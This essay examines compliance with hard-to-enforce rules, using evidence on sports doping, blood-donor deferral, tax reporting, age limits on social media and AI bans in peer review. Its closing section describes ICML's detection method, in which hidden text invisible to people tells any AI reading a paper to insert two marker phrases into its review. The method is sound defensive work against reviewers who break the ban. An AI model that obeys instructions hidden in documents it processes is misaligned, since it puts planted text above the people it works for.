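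Weightlifting was the most affected sport. According to *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, retests from the two Games found 61 violations, 58 of which involved one or both of two anabolic steroids. Laboratories had learned to detect the traces these drugs leave in the body for much longer than earlier tests could. In one men's event in London, the eight lifters caught included all three medallists.

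*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 134 doping violations that affected medals at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012. Retests uncovered 57 percent of them.

Later detection adds to the p in the expected penalty. Let p₁ be the chance of being caught at the time, r the chance that somebody retests the sample, and q the chance that the later test detects the drug. The overall chance of being caught is

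p = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × r × q.

If p₁ is 1 percent, r is 50 percent and q is 40 percent, p is about 21 percent. With a penalty of 100, the expected penalty rises from 1 to about 21, which is more than the 18 needed in the worked example to deter even someone with no conscience.

But a penalty years later is less frightening, because the athlete may have retired by then and a ban matters little to a retired athlete. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* reports that athletes think later retests deter only half as much as the risk of being caught soon after giving a sample. If we halve the later penalty, the expected penalty is about 11, and 18 percent of the scrupulous group still break the rule, compared with 42.5 percent without retests.

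Westmattelmann and colleagues simulated this trade-off. In each simulated competition, a laboratory tests the top three athletes and seven others chosen at random, and it catches a doper 20 percent of the time. It stores some of the samples, and the longer it keeps them, the more likely a retest is to succeed. Athletes decide whether to dope partly by how likely and how quick they expect punishment to be. Storing more samples and storing them for longer both reduced doping, but each increase helped less than the one before. The researchers chose the rates at which tests improve and the way athletes respond, so the model supports the logic of the argument more than any particular number.

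The real retests are strong evidence that stored samples catch dopers, but weaker evidence that they deter doping. The 61 weightlifters had doped anyway, perhaps because they didn't expect tests to improve so fast. Retesting also does little for the athletes they beat, and even less for honest athletes who gave up before the retest. In an earlier survey by Westmattelmann and others, elite athletes said that a medal several years late doesn't make up for missing the ceremony and the attention after a win.

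The argument also works only if the conduct leaves evidence that can be stored. A transfusion can leave traces in a blood sample, but a student who opens a textbook during a take-home exam may leave none.

### How many athletes dope

Around 1 percent of doping tests come back positive each year. That could mean that few athletes dope or that tests miss most of those who do, and surveys are the main way to find out which. But athletes have good reason to lie to researchers too.

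In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) used a method that hides which question each person answers. They surveyed 2,167 athletes in 2011, at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If it fell on the first to the tenth of a month, the athlete said whether that person was born between January and June. If it fell later in the month, the athlete said whether they themselves had knowingly doped in the past year. Nobody else knew whose birthday it was, so a "yes" did not show that the athlete had doped.

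The researchers can still work out the overall rate. Out of 900 athletes, about 300 will get the birthday question, and about 150 of them will say yes. If 411 say yes in all, the other 261 must come from the 600 who got the doping question, so about 43.5 percent of athletes dope. The actual estimates were 43.6 percent in Daegu and 57.1 percent in Doha. After allowing for athletes who might have misunderstood or ignored the instructions, the researchers put the figures at no less than 30 and 45 percent.

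One of the researchers, Andrea Petróczi, had also tried a different method at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one saying that they had doped in the past year, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement has an even chance of being true, so athletes who don't dope should average two, and any excess should come from doping. The averages were slightly below two, which would mean a negative doping rate, so some athletes must have given a number that was too low.

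Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, assumed that some athletes protected themselves by choosing a low answer at random, and estimated that 21.2 percent doped in Daegu and 10.6 percent in Doha. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes might instead have lost count, since they had to add up the true statements in their heads. With that assumption, the same answers gave much higher estimates.

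| Past-year doping (%) | Daegu | Doha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive tests at the event | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Birthday question or doping question | 43.6 | 57.1 |
| Counting true statements, some athletes hiding | 21.2 | 10.6 |
| Counting true statements, some athletes miscounting | 36.7 | 39.9 |

The University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works, published the positive test rates. The rates are per test, not per athlete, and each test covers only a short period, so some gap is to be expected.

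The low estimates may be far too low. In Doha, Petróczi's method also put dietary supplement use at 8.6 percent, although other research suggests that about 70 percent of elite athletes take supplements. If the method missed most supplement users, it may have missed most dopers too.

Careless answers push the high estimates towards 50 percent, because athletes who press a button at random say yes half the time, as would a group in which half dope. But carelessness can't easily explain the results. If 20 percent of the athletes in Daegu had really doped, nearly 80 percent of them would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 43.6 percent. Careless answers alone could produce an estimate above 50 percent, as in Doha, only if careless athletes preferred "yes". The higher estimates for these two events seem more credible, as far as anyone can tell, though neither isolates EPO and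 both are now 15 years old.

They are unusual, however. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies that used methods of this kind. It estimated that 14.1 percent of competitive athletes in surveys covering several sports had doped in the past year and 22.6 percent at some point. Many of these athletes competed at lower levels than those in Daegu, which could explain part of the difference. In studies that checked, an average of 29 percent of people had not followed the instructions. Direct questions give even lower figures. A 2024 survey, *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, found that 6.5 to 9.2 percent had used a banned substance or method in the past year.

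These figures give a rough estimate of p. Sagoe and colleagues put the share of tested athletes who receive a sanction at 0.6 to 0.7 percent a year. A doper's yearly chance of punishment is then a little under 5 percent if 14.1 percent of athletes dope, and about 1.5 percent if 43.6 percent do. Both estimates are probably too high, because some of those punished took a banned substance by accident. In the lax group from the worked example, 5 percent detection from the start is just enough to keep honest people in, and at 1.5 percent they leave. How much honest athletes lose by staying therefore depends partly on which survey estimate is closer to the truth.

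The chance of detection also affects the case for harsher penalties. In 2015 WADA doubled the standard ban from two years to four. In the worked example, doubling the penalty barely matters when the chance of detection is 1 percent, but when the chance is 5 percent, doubling the penalty lowers the threshold for cheating from 13 to 8. Dimeo (2014), in *Tougher rules on drugs in sport won't help detect more doping*, doubted that longer bans would close the gap between detected and actual doping, and worried about their effect on innocent athletes. He cited Callum Priestley, an English hurdler who retired at 21 after a two-year ban for a drug that may have come from his food.

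### Permitting EPO up to a safe limit

After several riders and two whole teams left the 2007 Tour de France over doping, Savulescu and Foddy argued that zero tolerance was bound to fail. They proposed measuring every rider's haematocrit before a race and excluding anyone above a safe level, perhaps 50 percent, whatever the cause. Riders below that level could use EPO, transfusions or anything else that raised their haematocrit.

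The proposal keeps the limit that the UCI set in 1997 but lifts the ban on doping below it. Under the UCI's rule, a rider who raised his level from 43 to 49 percent by doping passed the check but still had to lie about how he had done it. Under the proposal he would have nothing to hide. Savulescu and Foddy also thought it fairer, because a rider may legally get the same increase by training at altitude or sleeping in a tent that imitates it, and because some people are born with far more red cells than others. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won two Olympic golds in 1964, had a mutation that gave him 40 to 50 percent more red cells than his rivals. They thought it safer too, because riders could dope under medical supervision and would have no reason to prefer whatever was hardest to detect.

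The haematocrit test was described as simple, cheap and reliable, but one practical objection is that riders had been getting round it since 1997. A rider who could bring his reading down in half an hour could pass before the start and race well above the limit. Officials would need surprise checks, including during races, and they would again be trying to catch people who hide what they do.

As under open permission, a rider who doesn't want to take EPO would have to take it or lose. Savulescu and Foddy answer that a safe dose does little harm, so he gives up little by taking it. That depends on whether a hematocrit of 50 percent is safe for everybody. They acknowledge that the risk rises quickly above that level. Racing also dehydrates riders, which thickens their blood further.

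The limit would also restrict only what it measures. Once every rider was at 50 percent, anyone who wanted an advantage would have to look elsewhere, perhaps to growth hormone or a drug nobody has heard of. Savulescu and Foddy would extend the same approach to steroids by checking athletes' livers, hearts and cholesterol. That might limit the damage, but it gives a competitive athlete a reason to take as much as his body can stand.

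They also predicted failure a year before the passport was introduced. Marty and colleagues' evidence suggests that the passport made a ban on blood doping partly enforceable, which weakens the case for giving up on the ban. But the surveys suggest that many athletes in other sports still dope without being caught, so the prediction wasn't entirely wrong.

The strength of the proposal depends heavily on how many athletes already dope. If 90 percent do, permission would mostly spare them from lying, but if the figure is closer to 14 percent, it would put pressure on the other 86 percent to start. The promoters of the Enhanced Games, a private competition that allows doping, have suggested that a large share of athletes already use drugs in secret. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement*, by sports medicine professionals, argues instead that the available data suggest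 most athletes under WADA's rules do not.

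## Blood donation, tax returns and age limits

Athletes who hide doping have prizes and contracts to protect. Blood donors are usually unpaid, and one donor's lie takes nothing from other donors, so the loss that pushes honest people out of a contest (b × s in the payoff model) is zero. Taxpayers and children opening social media accounts don't compete for a prize, although a builder who hides cash earnings can undercut one who declares them. If people still lie in these settings, rivalry can't be the main reason.

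### A question nobody can check

In 1982 American doctors diagnosed AIDS in patients who had received transfusions. Blood services had no test for HIV until 1985, so many countries barred groups with high rates of infection from donating, usually for life. The bans covered any man who had ever had sex with another man.

Laboratories now test every donation, but the tests miss very recent infections. In Canada this "window period" lasts one to two weeks for HIV, according to O'Brien's *Surveillance Report* (2025), an annual account of infections among Canadian Blood Services' donors. Donors fill in a questionnaire beforehand, which is meant to exclude anyone who might be in the window period. Staff cannot check the answers, and Canadian donors who conceal a risk face no legal penalty (O'Brien, Osmond and Goldman, *Perceptions of donor screening*, 2025), so the expected penalty for lying is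 about zero.

As tests improved, many countries replaced the lifetime ban with a waiting period after a man last had sex with another man. Australia adopted 12 months in 2000, and England, Scotland and Wales did the same in 2011 before cutting it to three months in 2017. Canada went from a lifetime ban to five years in 2013, one year in 2016 and three months in 2019. The UK in 2021, Canada in 2022 and the United States in 2023 then stopped asking men whether they had sex with men and began asking every donor about recent sexual behaviour. China still has a lifetime ban.

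For men in the barred group, obeying a lifetime ban means never donating. The only men from that group who still give blood are those who lie, misunderstand the rule or have never heard of it.

### Who gave blood anyway

The best British evidence from the lifetime ban comes from Grenfell, Nutland and colleagues, in *Views and experiences of men who have sex with men*. They put questions on a general household survey in 2009 and 2010, which reached men who had no connection with gay organisations or websites. Of the 474 men who reported oral or anal sex with a man, 10.6 percent had given blood after the rule barred them, and 2.5 percent (11 men) had done so in the past year.

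Two surveys from other countries found much higher figures. *Time-limited deferral scenarios and blood donation intentions* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33 percent of 2,725 men surveyed in China in 2024 had given blood at some point. *Attitudes, perceptions and knowledge among men who have sex with men* (Levy, Olmer and colleagues, 2017) reports on 492 men in Israel surveyed through a gay dating website in 2014. Of these, 372 had donated, and 234 of the donors (48 percent of everyone surveyed) said they had made a false statement about their sexual orientation.

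The Israeli figure is the most striking, because Israel made it easy to avoid lying. The form described risky situations instead of asking men directly whether they had had sex with men, and a donor to whom one applied could tick a box marked "not for transfusion" without giving a reason. Only 879 of the 1.2 million volunteers registered since 1987 had excluded themselves because of risky behaviour. But over 95 percent of Israeli donations come from mobile blood drives in schools, workplaces and the army, where people go as a group and a commander or manager may encourage them. Levy and colleagues think it may be hard to hold back there without inviting questions. A British man had a similar difficulty because he worked with his father, who did not know he was gay, so he could not explain why he shouldn't give blood.

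Both foreign figures are imprecise measures of how many men lied. The Israeli survey counted a man as having made a false statement even if he gave blood before he first had sex with a man. Men who choose to fill in a questionnaire about blood donation are also probably more likely than others to have donated. The Chinese survey recruited through clinics and community groups, and some of its donors may also have given blood before the ban applied to them. One man told the interviewers that he had not donated for a long time, since learning of the ban.

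Some of the British men also broke the rule because they did not know what it was. Only a quarter of the men with any male sexual experience knew that oral or anal sex with a man barred them, and almost a third thought that only unprotected sex did. Others knew the rule but decided that it did not apply to them, some because they had had sex with a man only once, long ago. One had been raped and could not bring himself to count it. Another answered no to the question because "I knew for a fact that my blood was healthy". Men who called themselves gay were less likely to have broken the rule (5.2 percent) than men who did not (15.5 percent).

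Unlike Armstrong, a donor who lies gains only the chance to do something generous, and he usually believes the lie harms nobody. Between 2005 and 2022, O'Brien and colleagues interviewed first-time Canadian donors, 798 who had tested positive for an infection and 3,192 similar donors who had not. Nearly all said they had answered truthfully, but 21 percent of the infected donors and 16 percent of the others agreed that it is all right not to answer truthfully if you know your blood is safe. Of the donors who held this view, 94 percent still believed that their own answers had been truthful. They seem to have answered each question as if it were about whether their blood was safe, much as some cyclists took "clean" to mean that they had never failed a test.

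A donor can be wrong about his blood, as the infected donors were, and most donors who learn of a positive test are surprised by it. But people who lie on the form may be safer than the group the rule is meant to exclude. Levy and colleagues cite an American study in which men who donated in breach of the rule had much lower rates of HIV than men who have sex with men in general. Akerlof's market drives out the best cars, but the men who still donate may be disproportionately healthy, partly because a man who knows he has HIV rarely tries to give blood.

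### What shorter waiting periods changed

After Britain began requiring men to wait 12 months after sex with another man before giving blood, its blood services emailed donors an anonymous questionnaire throughout 2013. MDedge's *Survey*, a report from a 2015 conference, gives the results. Among 22,776 men who replied, 242 had ever had sex with men, and 73 of those had done so in the previous 12 months. The survey implied that 99.7 percent of all male donors obeyed the rule, but only about 70 percent of those who had ever had sex with men did.

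Both percentages are correct. The first shows that the rule's failures add little risk to the blood supply, because few donors are in the affected group. The second shows how often the rule fails among the people it affects, which matters more for the claim that unenforceable rules make people lie.

The 30 percent in breach is not comparable with the 10.6 percent under the lifetime ban, because the earlier survey asked men who had had sex with men whether they had ever donated unlawfully, while the later one asked donors whether they were within the rule. Under the lifetime ban, every donor in the second survey who had had sex with a man since 1985 would have been in breach. The researchers estimated that the UK had 5,471 such donors, of whom 1,759 broke the 12-month rule. The new rule therefore put about two-thirds of them, including some who may have been lying for years, within the law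 without any change in their behaviour.

Much the same happened in Canada when it moved to a five-year ban. Canadian Blood Services' *Report on donor selection criteria* found that compliance improved because men whose last sexual contact with a man was more than five years ago had become eligible. A shorter ban removes some people's reason to lie, but neither the British nor the Canadian counts can show whether it makes anyone still covered by the ban more truthful, because nobody followed the same men from one rule to the next.

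Britain had expected the move to a 12-month waiting period to raise the risk from HIV by 0.5 percent, but a comparison of the three years before and after found no increase in HIV, hepatitis B, hepatitis C or syphilis among donors. The later cut to three months had no visible effect on safety either, according to Scotblood's *For the Assessment of Individualised Risk (FAIR) report*. Canadian Blood Services' *Risk of HIV did not change with expanding eligibility criteria* covers 10.2 million donations between 2010 and 2021, when Canada shortened the waiting period three times. HIV rates among donors stayed the same, and by the end the estimated chance of an infected donation getting past the tests was 0.05 per million.

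These results suggest that any effect is small, but they can't rule one out. Canada found between zero and four HIV-positive donations a year in the five years to 2024, and with numbers that low, even a 50% increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Asking everybody the same questions

In September 2022 Canada stopped asking men about sex with men. It now asks all donors whether they have recently had a new sexual partner or more than one, and whether they had anal sex with them. Those who have must wait three months to donate. The new rule is fairer and sounds closer to a disclosure rule, but it isn't one, because a donor who admits to the behaviour still can't give blood that day. The disclosure cost, D, now falls on different people.

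Canadian Blood Services surveyed donors anonymously before and after the change. Before it, when the behaviour was allowed for most people, 0.86 percent of donors reported it. Afterwards, when anyone with the behaviour should have been turned away, 0.76 percent reported it. The difference could be due to chance. O'Brien concludes that 87 percent of donors with the behaviour were breaking the new rule by giving blood.

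Her records of people turned away fit that estimate. The new questions led clinics to turn away 0.10 percent of the people who came to donate. If another 0.76 percent should have been turned away and weren't, the questions stopped about one in eight of those they were meant to stop. Only 33 and 28 percent of invited donors answered the surveys, and those who didn't may have been more or less careful than those who did.

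Most of the people in breach had probably been eligible a month earlier. They had given blood before with the same sex life, and nothing had happened. O'Brien suggests that many decide for themselves whether they are a risk. Evidence from France offers some support for this. France defers anyone who has had more than one sexual partner in the past four months, which is common and which people regard as low risk, and compliance is poor. How much a donor minds giving a false answer seems to depend less on the donor than on whether the question strikes him or her as sensible.

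HIV rates again stayed about the same. Between September 2022 and the end of 2024, eight donations in Canada tested positive for HIV, seven of blood and one of plasma. In Britain, which asks similar questions, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Safe Supplies 2024 annual review* reports that most of the 23,861 donors who answered a survey were eligible, though only 16 percent of those invited replied.

All of these figures rely on people admitting in a survey what they hid on a form. *Nondisclosure of use of antiretroviral medications in Canadian blood donors* (2025) avoided that problem by testing stored samples of donated blood for PrEP, a preventive medicine for people at risk of HIV. PrEP greatly reduces the chance of infection but can also delay a positive test, so donors must say if they have taken it in the past four months. Everyone whose blood was tested had therefore denied taking it. The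 tests found the drugs in none of 520 first-time male donors from large cities, but in 14 of 85 men whom the service had previously turned away for taking PrEP or a similar treatment after exposure.

The drugs have a half-life of three or four days, so these 14 men had taken them very recently. They also knew the rule, because it had already kept them from donating once. This is the clearest case of lying in the evidence on blood donation, and the men had told the truth the first time. Being turned away presumably taught them which answer to avoid. But the group was small, the researchers picked it because trouble was likely, and 71 of the 85 men had no trace of the drugs.

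### What people say they would do

Supporters of shorter waiting periods often argue that more men would obey a rule they found reasonable. The evidence for this is mostly about what men say they would do. In Israel, about two-thirds of the men who had made false statements said they would or might comply if the country replaced its permanent ban with a temporary one. Either 23 or 27 percent (the paper gives both figures) said they would carry on as before as long as the rule singled out men who have sex with men.

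Wu and colleagues asked Chinese men whether they would plan to donate in the next five years if they were eligible under each of four waiting periods. They also asked about recent anal sex with men, which shows roughly how many already met each condition.

| Waiting period | Willing to donate (%) | Willing and already eligible (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 31 | 12 |
| 6 months | 34 | 14 |
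| 3 months | 42 | 19 |
| 1 month | 54 | 29 |

Under a 12-month rule, nearly two-thirds of the willing men would have to give up sex with men for a time, not donate, or lie. Under a one-month rule, nearly half would. The survey doesn't show which they would choose. About a third of these men had already given blood under a rule that barred them all, so it would be rash to assume that they would all wait.

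The answers may also overstate how often the men would donate. Men who had donated before had done so about 0.2 times a year, but those willing to donate under the new rules planned to do so nearly 0.7 times a year. The ban may have held some of them back, but people tend to promise more good deeds than they carry out.

Brennan, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness and eligibility to donate blood under 12-month and 3-month deferral policies*, found a similar pattern in Ontario. Of 447 men, 24.4 percent were willing to donate under a 12-month rule and 42.3 percent under a three-month one, but only 5.4 and 12.3 percent were both willing and eligible. In Australia, Gahan, Seed and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived risk of HIV transmission by blood transfusion*, asked men whether they would answer detailed questions about their sex lives honestly if the answers decided whether they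 could donate. Of those asked, 71 percent said yes, 3 percent said no, and the rest didn't know or didn't answer. Among men who told nobody that they had sex with men, only 44 percent said yes. Of the 204 men in the same survey who had given blood since 1984, 23 percent had had sex with a man in the 12 months before donating, which broke every version of the Australian rule up to then.

The Ontario survey is also one of the few to ask why people stay away. Of the 119 men who explained their lack of interest in giving blood, 32 (26.9 percent) blamed the policy. Fifteen of them called it discriminatory, and eight had worked out that they were ineligible. Almost as many men, 26.1 percent, disliked needles or blood. The rule can also put off people it does not exclude. *Questions on travel and sexual behaviours negatively impact ethnic minority donor recruitment*, a British study, found that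 questions about travel and partners' origins discouraged a high proportion of people from ethnic minorities from donating, partly because they had experienced discrimination in the health service. The rule drives these honest people away because it insults them, not because others cheat.

### Income that somebody else reports

Tax is a better test of whether honesty depends on character or on the chance of being caught, because the same taxpayer often has some income that the authorities can check and some that they can't. Employers report wages to the tax office and banks report interest, but no one else reports what a plumber is paid in cash.

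In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited the 2006 returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent some taxpayers letters warning of a possible audit.

The auditors found that people had hidden about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and roughly 40 percent of the income, net of losses and expenses, that only the taxpayer reported. Denmark's overall evasion rate was only about 2 percent because third parties reported around 95 percent of all income. The letters, and having been audited the year before, made people declare more of the income that only they could report, but had no effect on income reported by third parties, which was already declared almost entirely correctly.

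The US Internal Revenue Service also finds more misreporting where income is harder to check. Its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022*, published in 2024, put the tax that Americans failed to pay on time at $696 billion. It estimated that they misreport about 1 percent of wages, which employers both report and withhold tax from. The estimated rate is 6 percent for income with substantial third-party reporting but no withholding, such as pensions, 15 percent for income with partial reporting, and 55 percent for income with little or no reporting.

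Because employers report salaries, the authorities will almost certainly catch a taxpayer who leaves one out, so even somebody with no conscience has reason to declare it. High compliance on wages is therefore almost no evidence of how honest wage earners are. Kleven and colleagues also found that traits such as sex and age explained much less of the evasion than whether a person had income that nobody else reported.

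Character is still relevant. People declared well over half of the Danish income that nobody else could confirm, net of deductions, and a little under half of the American equivalent, although the chance of an audit was low. Some of them would have felt bad about lying, some feared an audit more than they needed to, and some sent invoices to business customers who kept records. The studies can't separate these motives. They measure money rather than people, so a misreporting rate of 40 percent could mean that everybody hid two-fifths of this income or that a minority hid nearly all of theirs. Some misreporting is also honest error. The Danish rate counts only what auditors found, while the American one adds an estimate of what they missed, so the difference doesn't show that Americans are less honest than Danes.

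Neither study counts people who left self-employment. A tradesman who declares all his income may lose work to a cheaper rival and take a waged job, which would move him from the group that appears dishonest to the one that appears honest, though he is no more honest than before. People who want to evade tax may also choose self-employment.

### Children who say they are older

Many American websites set a minimum age of 13 because a 1998 law requires them to get a parent's consent before collecting data from younger children. For years they enforced the limit by asking for a date of birth.

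Boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011), in *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age*, surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Fifty-five percent of the parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account. Of those parents, 82 percent had known when the child signed up, and 76 percent had helped. A child must feel almost no reluctance to lie when a parent is typing in the date. Like the blood donors, these parents thought the rule did not fit their case, and many mistook the age limit for advice about suitable content.

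The remaining 45 percent include children who obeyed the rule, children who had no interest and children whose parents didn't know. The survey doesn't distinguish between these groups. The lie may also cause harm later. A child who signs up at eight and claims to be 13 will be 18 in the site's records at 13, and the site will then treat them as an adult. The British communications regulator Ofcom reported in *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile were registered as adults.

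Australia holds platforms responsible, rather than the children who lie about their age. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and asking for a date of birth is not enough. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents who get round the rule face no penalty. The eSafety Commissioner said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks.

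That is a large effect for a rule that children had broken so freely. But Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the count is nearly two accounts per child, and some of the accounts may have been dormant or duplicates. The figure also leaves out new accounts that children opened with a false age or a parent's face, and children who kept watching without logging in. It shows that companies can find many underage users when they face fines for missing them, but not how many children left social media.

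### How large the effects are

The figures below use different denominators, so small differences between them mean nothing.

| Rule | Measure | Breach (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK lifetime ban on blood donation | Barred men who had ever donated | 10.6 |
| Chinese lifetime ban | Men surveyed who had ever donated | 33 |
| Canadian questions for all donors | Donors with the behaviour who gave blood anyway | 87 |
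| Canadian rule on PrEP | Men once turned away who later tested positive for the drugs | 16.5 |
| Danish tax, reported by others | Income hidden | about 0.3 |
| Danish tax, reported only by the taxpayer | Income hidden | about 40 |
| US tax, wages | Income misreported | 1 |
| US tax, little or no reporting | Income misreported | 55 |
| Facebook's minimum age of 13 | American 12-year-olds with an account | 55 |

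Outside reporting makes the largest difference. It cuts misreporting on tax returns by a factor of more than 50 in the United States and more than 100 in Denmark. Shortening the British waiting period for blood donors from a lifetime to 12 months cut the share of affected donors in breach by a factor of about three, and did so by changing who counted as in breach. Where nobody can check, the rate of misreporting or breach ranges from about a tenth to nearly nine-tenths, and it tends to be highest when people have always done the thing without harm and see no reason to stop. The share of people who stay away because of a rule is much smaller wherever anyone has counted it. In Ontario, 32 of 447 men, or 7 percent, gave the blood rule as their reason for not being interested in donating.

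## Bans on using AI in peer review and coursework

Academic conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers before accepting them, but organisers cannot watch reviewers at work. Many reviewers now have an AI that could read the paper and write the review for them. In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, banned reviewers from using AI at all. For 2026 its organisers offered reviewers a choice and ran a randomised trial, which makes ICML the best-documented case of a ban on AI use.

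### Two policies at ICML

The organisers first surveyed 1,100 randomly chosen people who had reviewed in 2025, and 150 replied. Several of these asked why the survey had left out a complete ban, so the organisers put that option to another 500 reviewers, of whom 74 replied. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40 percent of the second group of respondents strongly preferred a complete ban for their own reviewing, and about 30 percent strongly preferred a policy that let them use AI. About 40 percent of respondents also indicated that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

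Only about one in seven people replied to either survey, and with 74 replies a figure of 30 percent could easily be off by ten points. The threat to stop reviewing should also be given somewhat less weight, because everyone surveyed had reviewed for ICML 2025 under a complete ban. Those who said a ban might drive them away had therefore either followed one that year or ignored it. Leaving isn't always easy either, because each paper's authors must nominate one of themselves as a reviewer.

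The organisers settled on two policies. One banned reviewers from using AI at any stage. The other let them use it to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist that only reviewers under the ban handle their paper, but only if they were willing to review under the ban themselves.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy would do, so nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy ended up under it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports one exception, the 486 reviewers recruited while reviewing was under way, who had to follow the ban without being asked.

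Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16 percent wanted the ban, 34 percent wanted the permissive policy and 50 percent would accept either. Most reviewers under the ban had therefore agreed to it without particularly wanting it. Still, this was about as favourable a test of a ban as possible, because nearly everyone under it could have asked for the permissive policy instead.

### Hidden phrases in the papers

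To catch people who broke the ban, the organisers hid text in each paper's file, readable by an AI but invisible to a person, that told the AI to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair is less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer would probably submit both phrases. Somebody then read every suspicious review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only commenting on it.

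The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 percent of all the conference's reviews and about 1.5 percent of those under the ban. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted. The rejections also penalised the reviewers' co-authors, who may have known nothing about the violations.

Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of falsely accusing even one reviewer, across all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, at one in 10,000. The risk to any one honest reviewer was therefore far smaller. Their evidence is much better than what Brown had against its students, because it identifies individuals.

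But the 1 percent includes only careless people. The organisers said the check might catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". The check would miss a reviewer who put the AI's points into their own words or only asked the AI to explain a proof. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. At least 506 people broke a rule they had accepted, but the figure is almost no evidence of whether the rest were honest.

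Kim and colleagues also surveyed participants anonymously in July 2026, leaving out those already caught, and got 1,486 replies. They also ran some of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

| Measure | Under the ban (%) | Under the permissive policy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5 | 91.5 |
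| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 51.8 | 64.6 |

The survey figure is probably too low, because conscientious reviewers were more likely to reply. Winners of ICML's top reviewing award made up 41 percent of respondents but 25 percent of all reviewers, although adjusting for this raised the figure only to 23.3 percent. Pangram's figure may be too high, because the ban exempted ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, some of which now contain AI and may leave similar traces. A true rate between a fifth and a half of reviews or reviewers seems a reasonable guess.

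The 506 were about 4.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban. If 22.5 percent of the others used AI too, ICML caught about one in six of those who broke the rule. That average combines people who pasted in the AI's answer, and ran a high risk of having a paper rejected, with people who spent a few minutes rewording it, and ran almost none. The penalty was therefore a weaker deterrent than the average suggests. Some respondents called the detection method "already obsolete", and if ICML uses it again, many of the people it would have caught will probably reword the AI's answer.

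### What the ban changed

The organisers randomly assigned some of the reviewers who would accept either policy to one of the two. Pangram classed 48.2 percent of reviews from the group under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent from the permissive group. Because assignment was random, the ban itself probably caused most of that difference, even though most offenders could get around it. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 61.7 percent mentioned following the policy.

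These people lost time by being honest, because about three-quarters of the reviewers who did use AI said it had saved them time. But reviewers don't compete with each other for a prize, and those who obey the ban lose an evening without losing their place in the field. They therefore face little of the pressure that drove clean riders out of cycling. The trial could not test whether a ban drives people away for other reasons, because those most likely to resent it were under the permissive policy.

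The permissive policy did not make everyone honest either. Of the 425 reviewers who remembered being under it, 36.5 percent admitted to at least one use that it forbade. About 24 percent had asked the AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 16 percent had let it draft an outline or parts of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they could not tell what was allowed. Some may have broken the rule without knowing it, and in those cases the rule is more at fault than the reviewer.

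It is less clear whether any of this did harm. Papers that the organisers randomly moved to the ban had an acceptance rate of 27.0 percent, against 26.5 percent for those left under the permissive policy, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer. Because many reviewers ignored their policy, the trial compares the two policies rather than reviews written with and without AI. Acceptance rates also don't measure whether the ban served one of its purposes, which was to respect authors who did not want anyone to give their unpublished work to an AI.

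Reviewers drew opposite conclusions from the difficulty of enforcement. Some wrote that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and preferred to permit AI and judge the quality of the reviews. Others thought that if nobody can police the line between permitted and forbidden uses, a complete ban is the only defensible rule. Both groups were small. Of the 723 people who answered a question about imperfect compliance, only 29 said outright that it would change their preferred policy.

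### The reaction at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, also used hidden instructions in 2026. Its rules forbid reviewers to use AI except on certain papers, and then only through a tool the conference supplies (NeurIPS, 2026). The form for each review includes a statement that the reviewer has followed the conference's rules, including those on AI, so a reviewer who has pasted the paper into ChatGPT lies by submitting the form.

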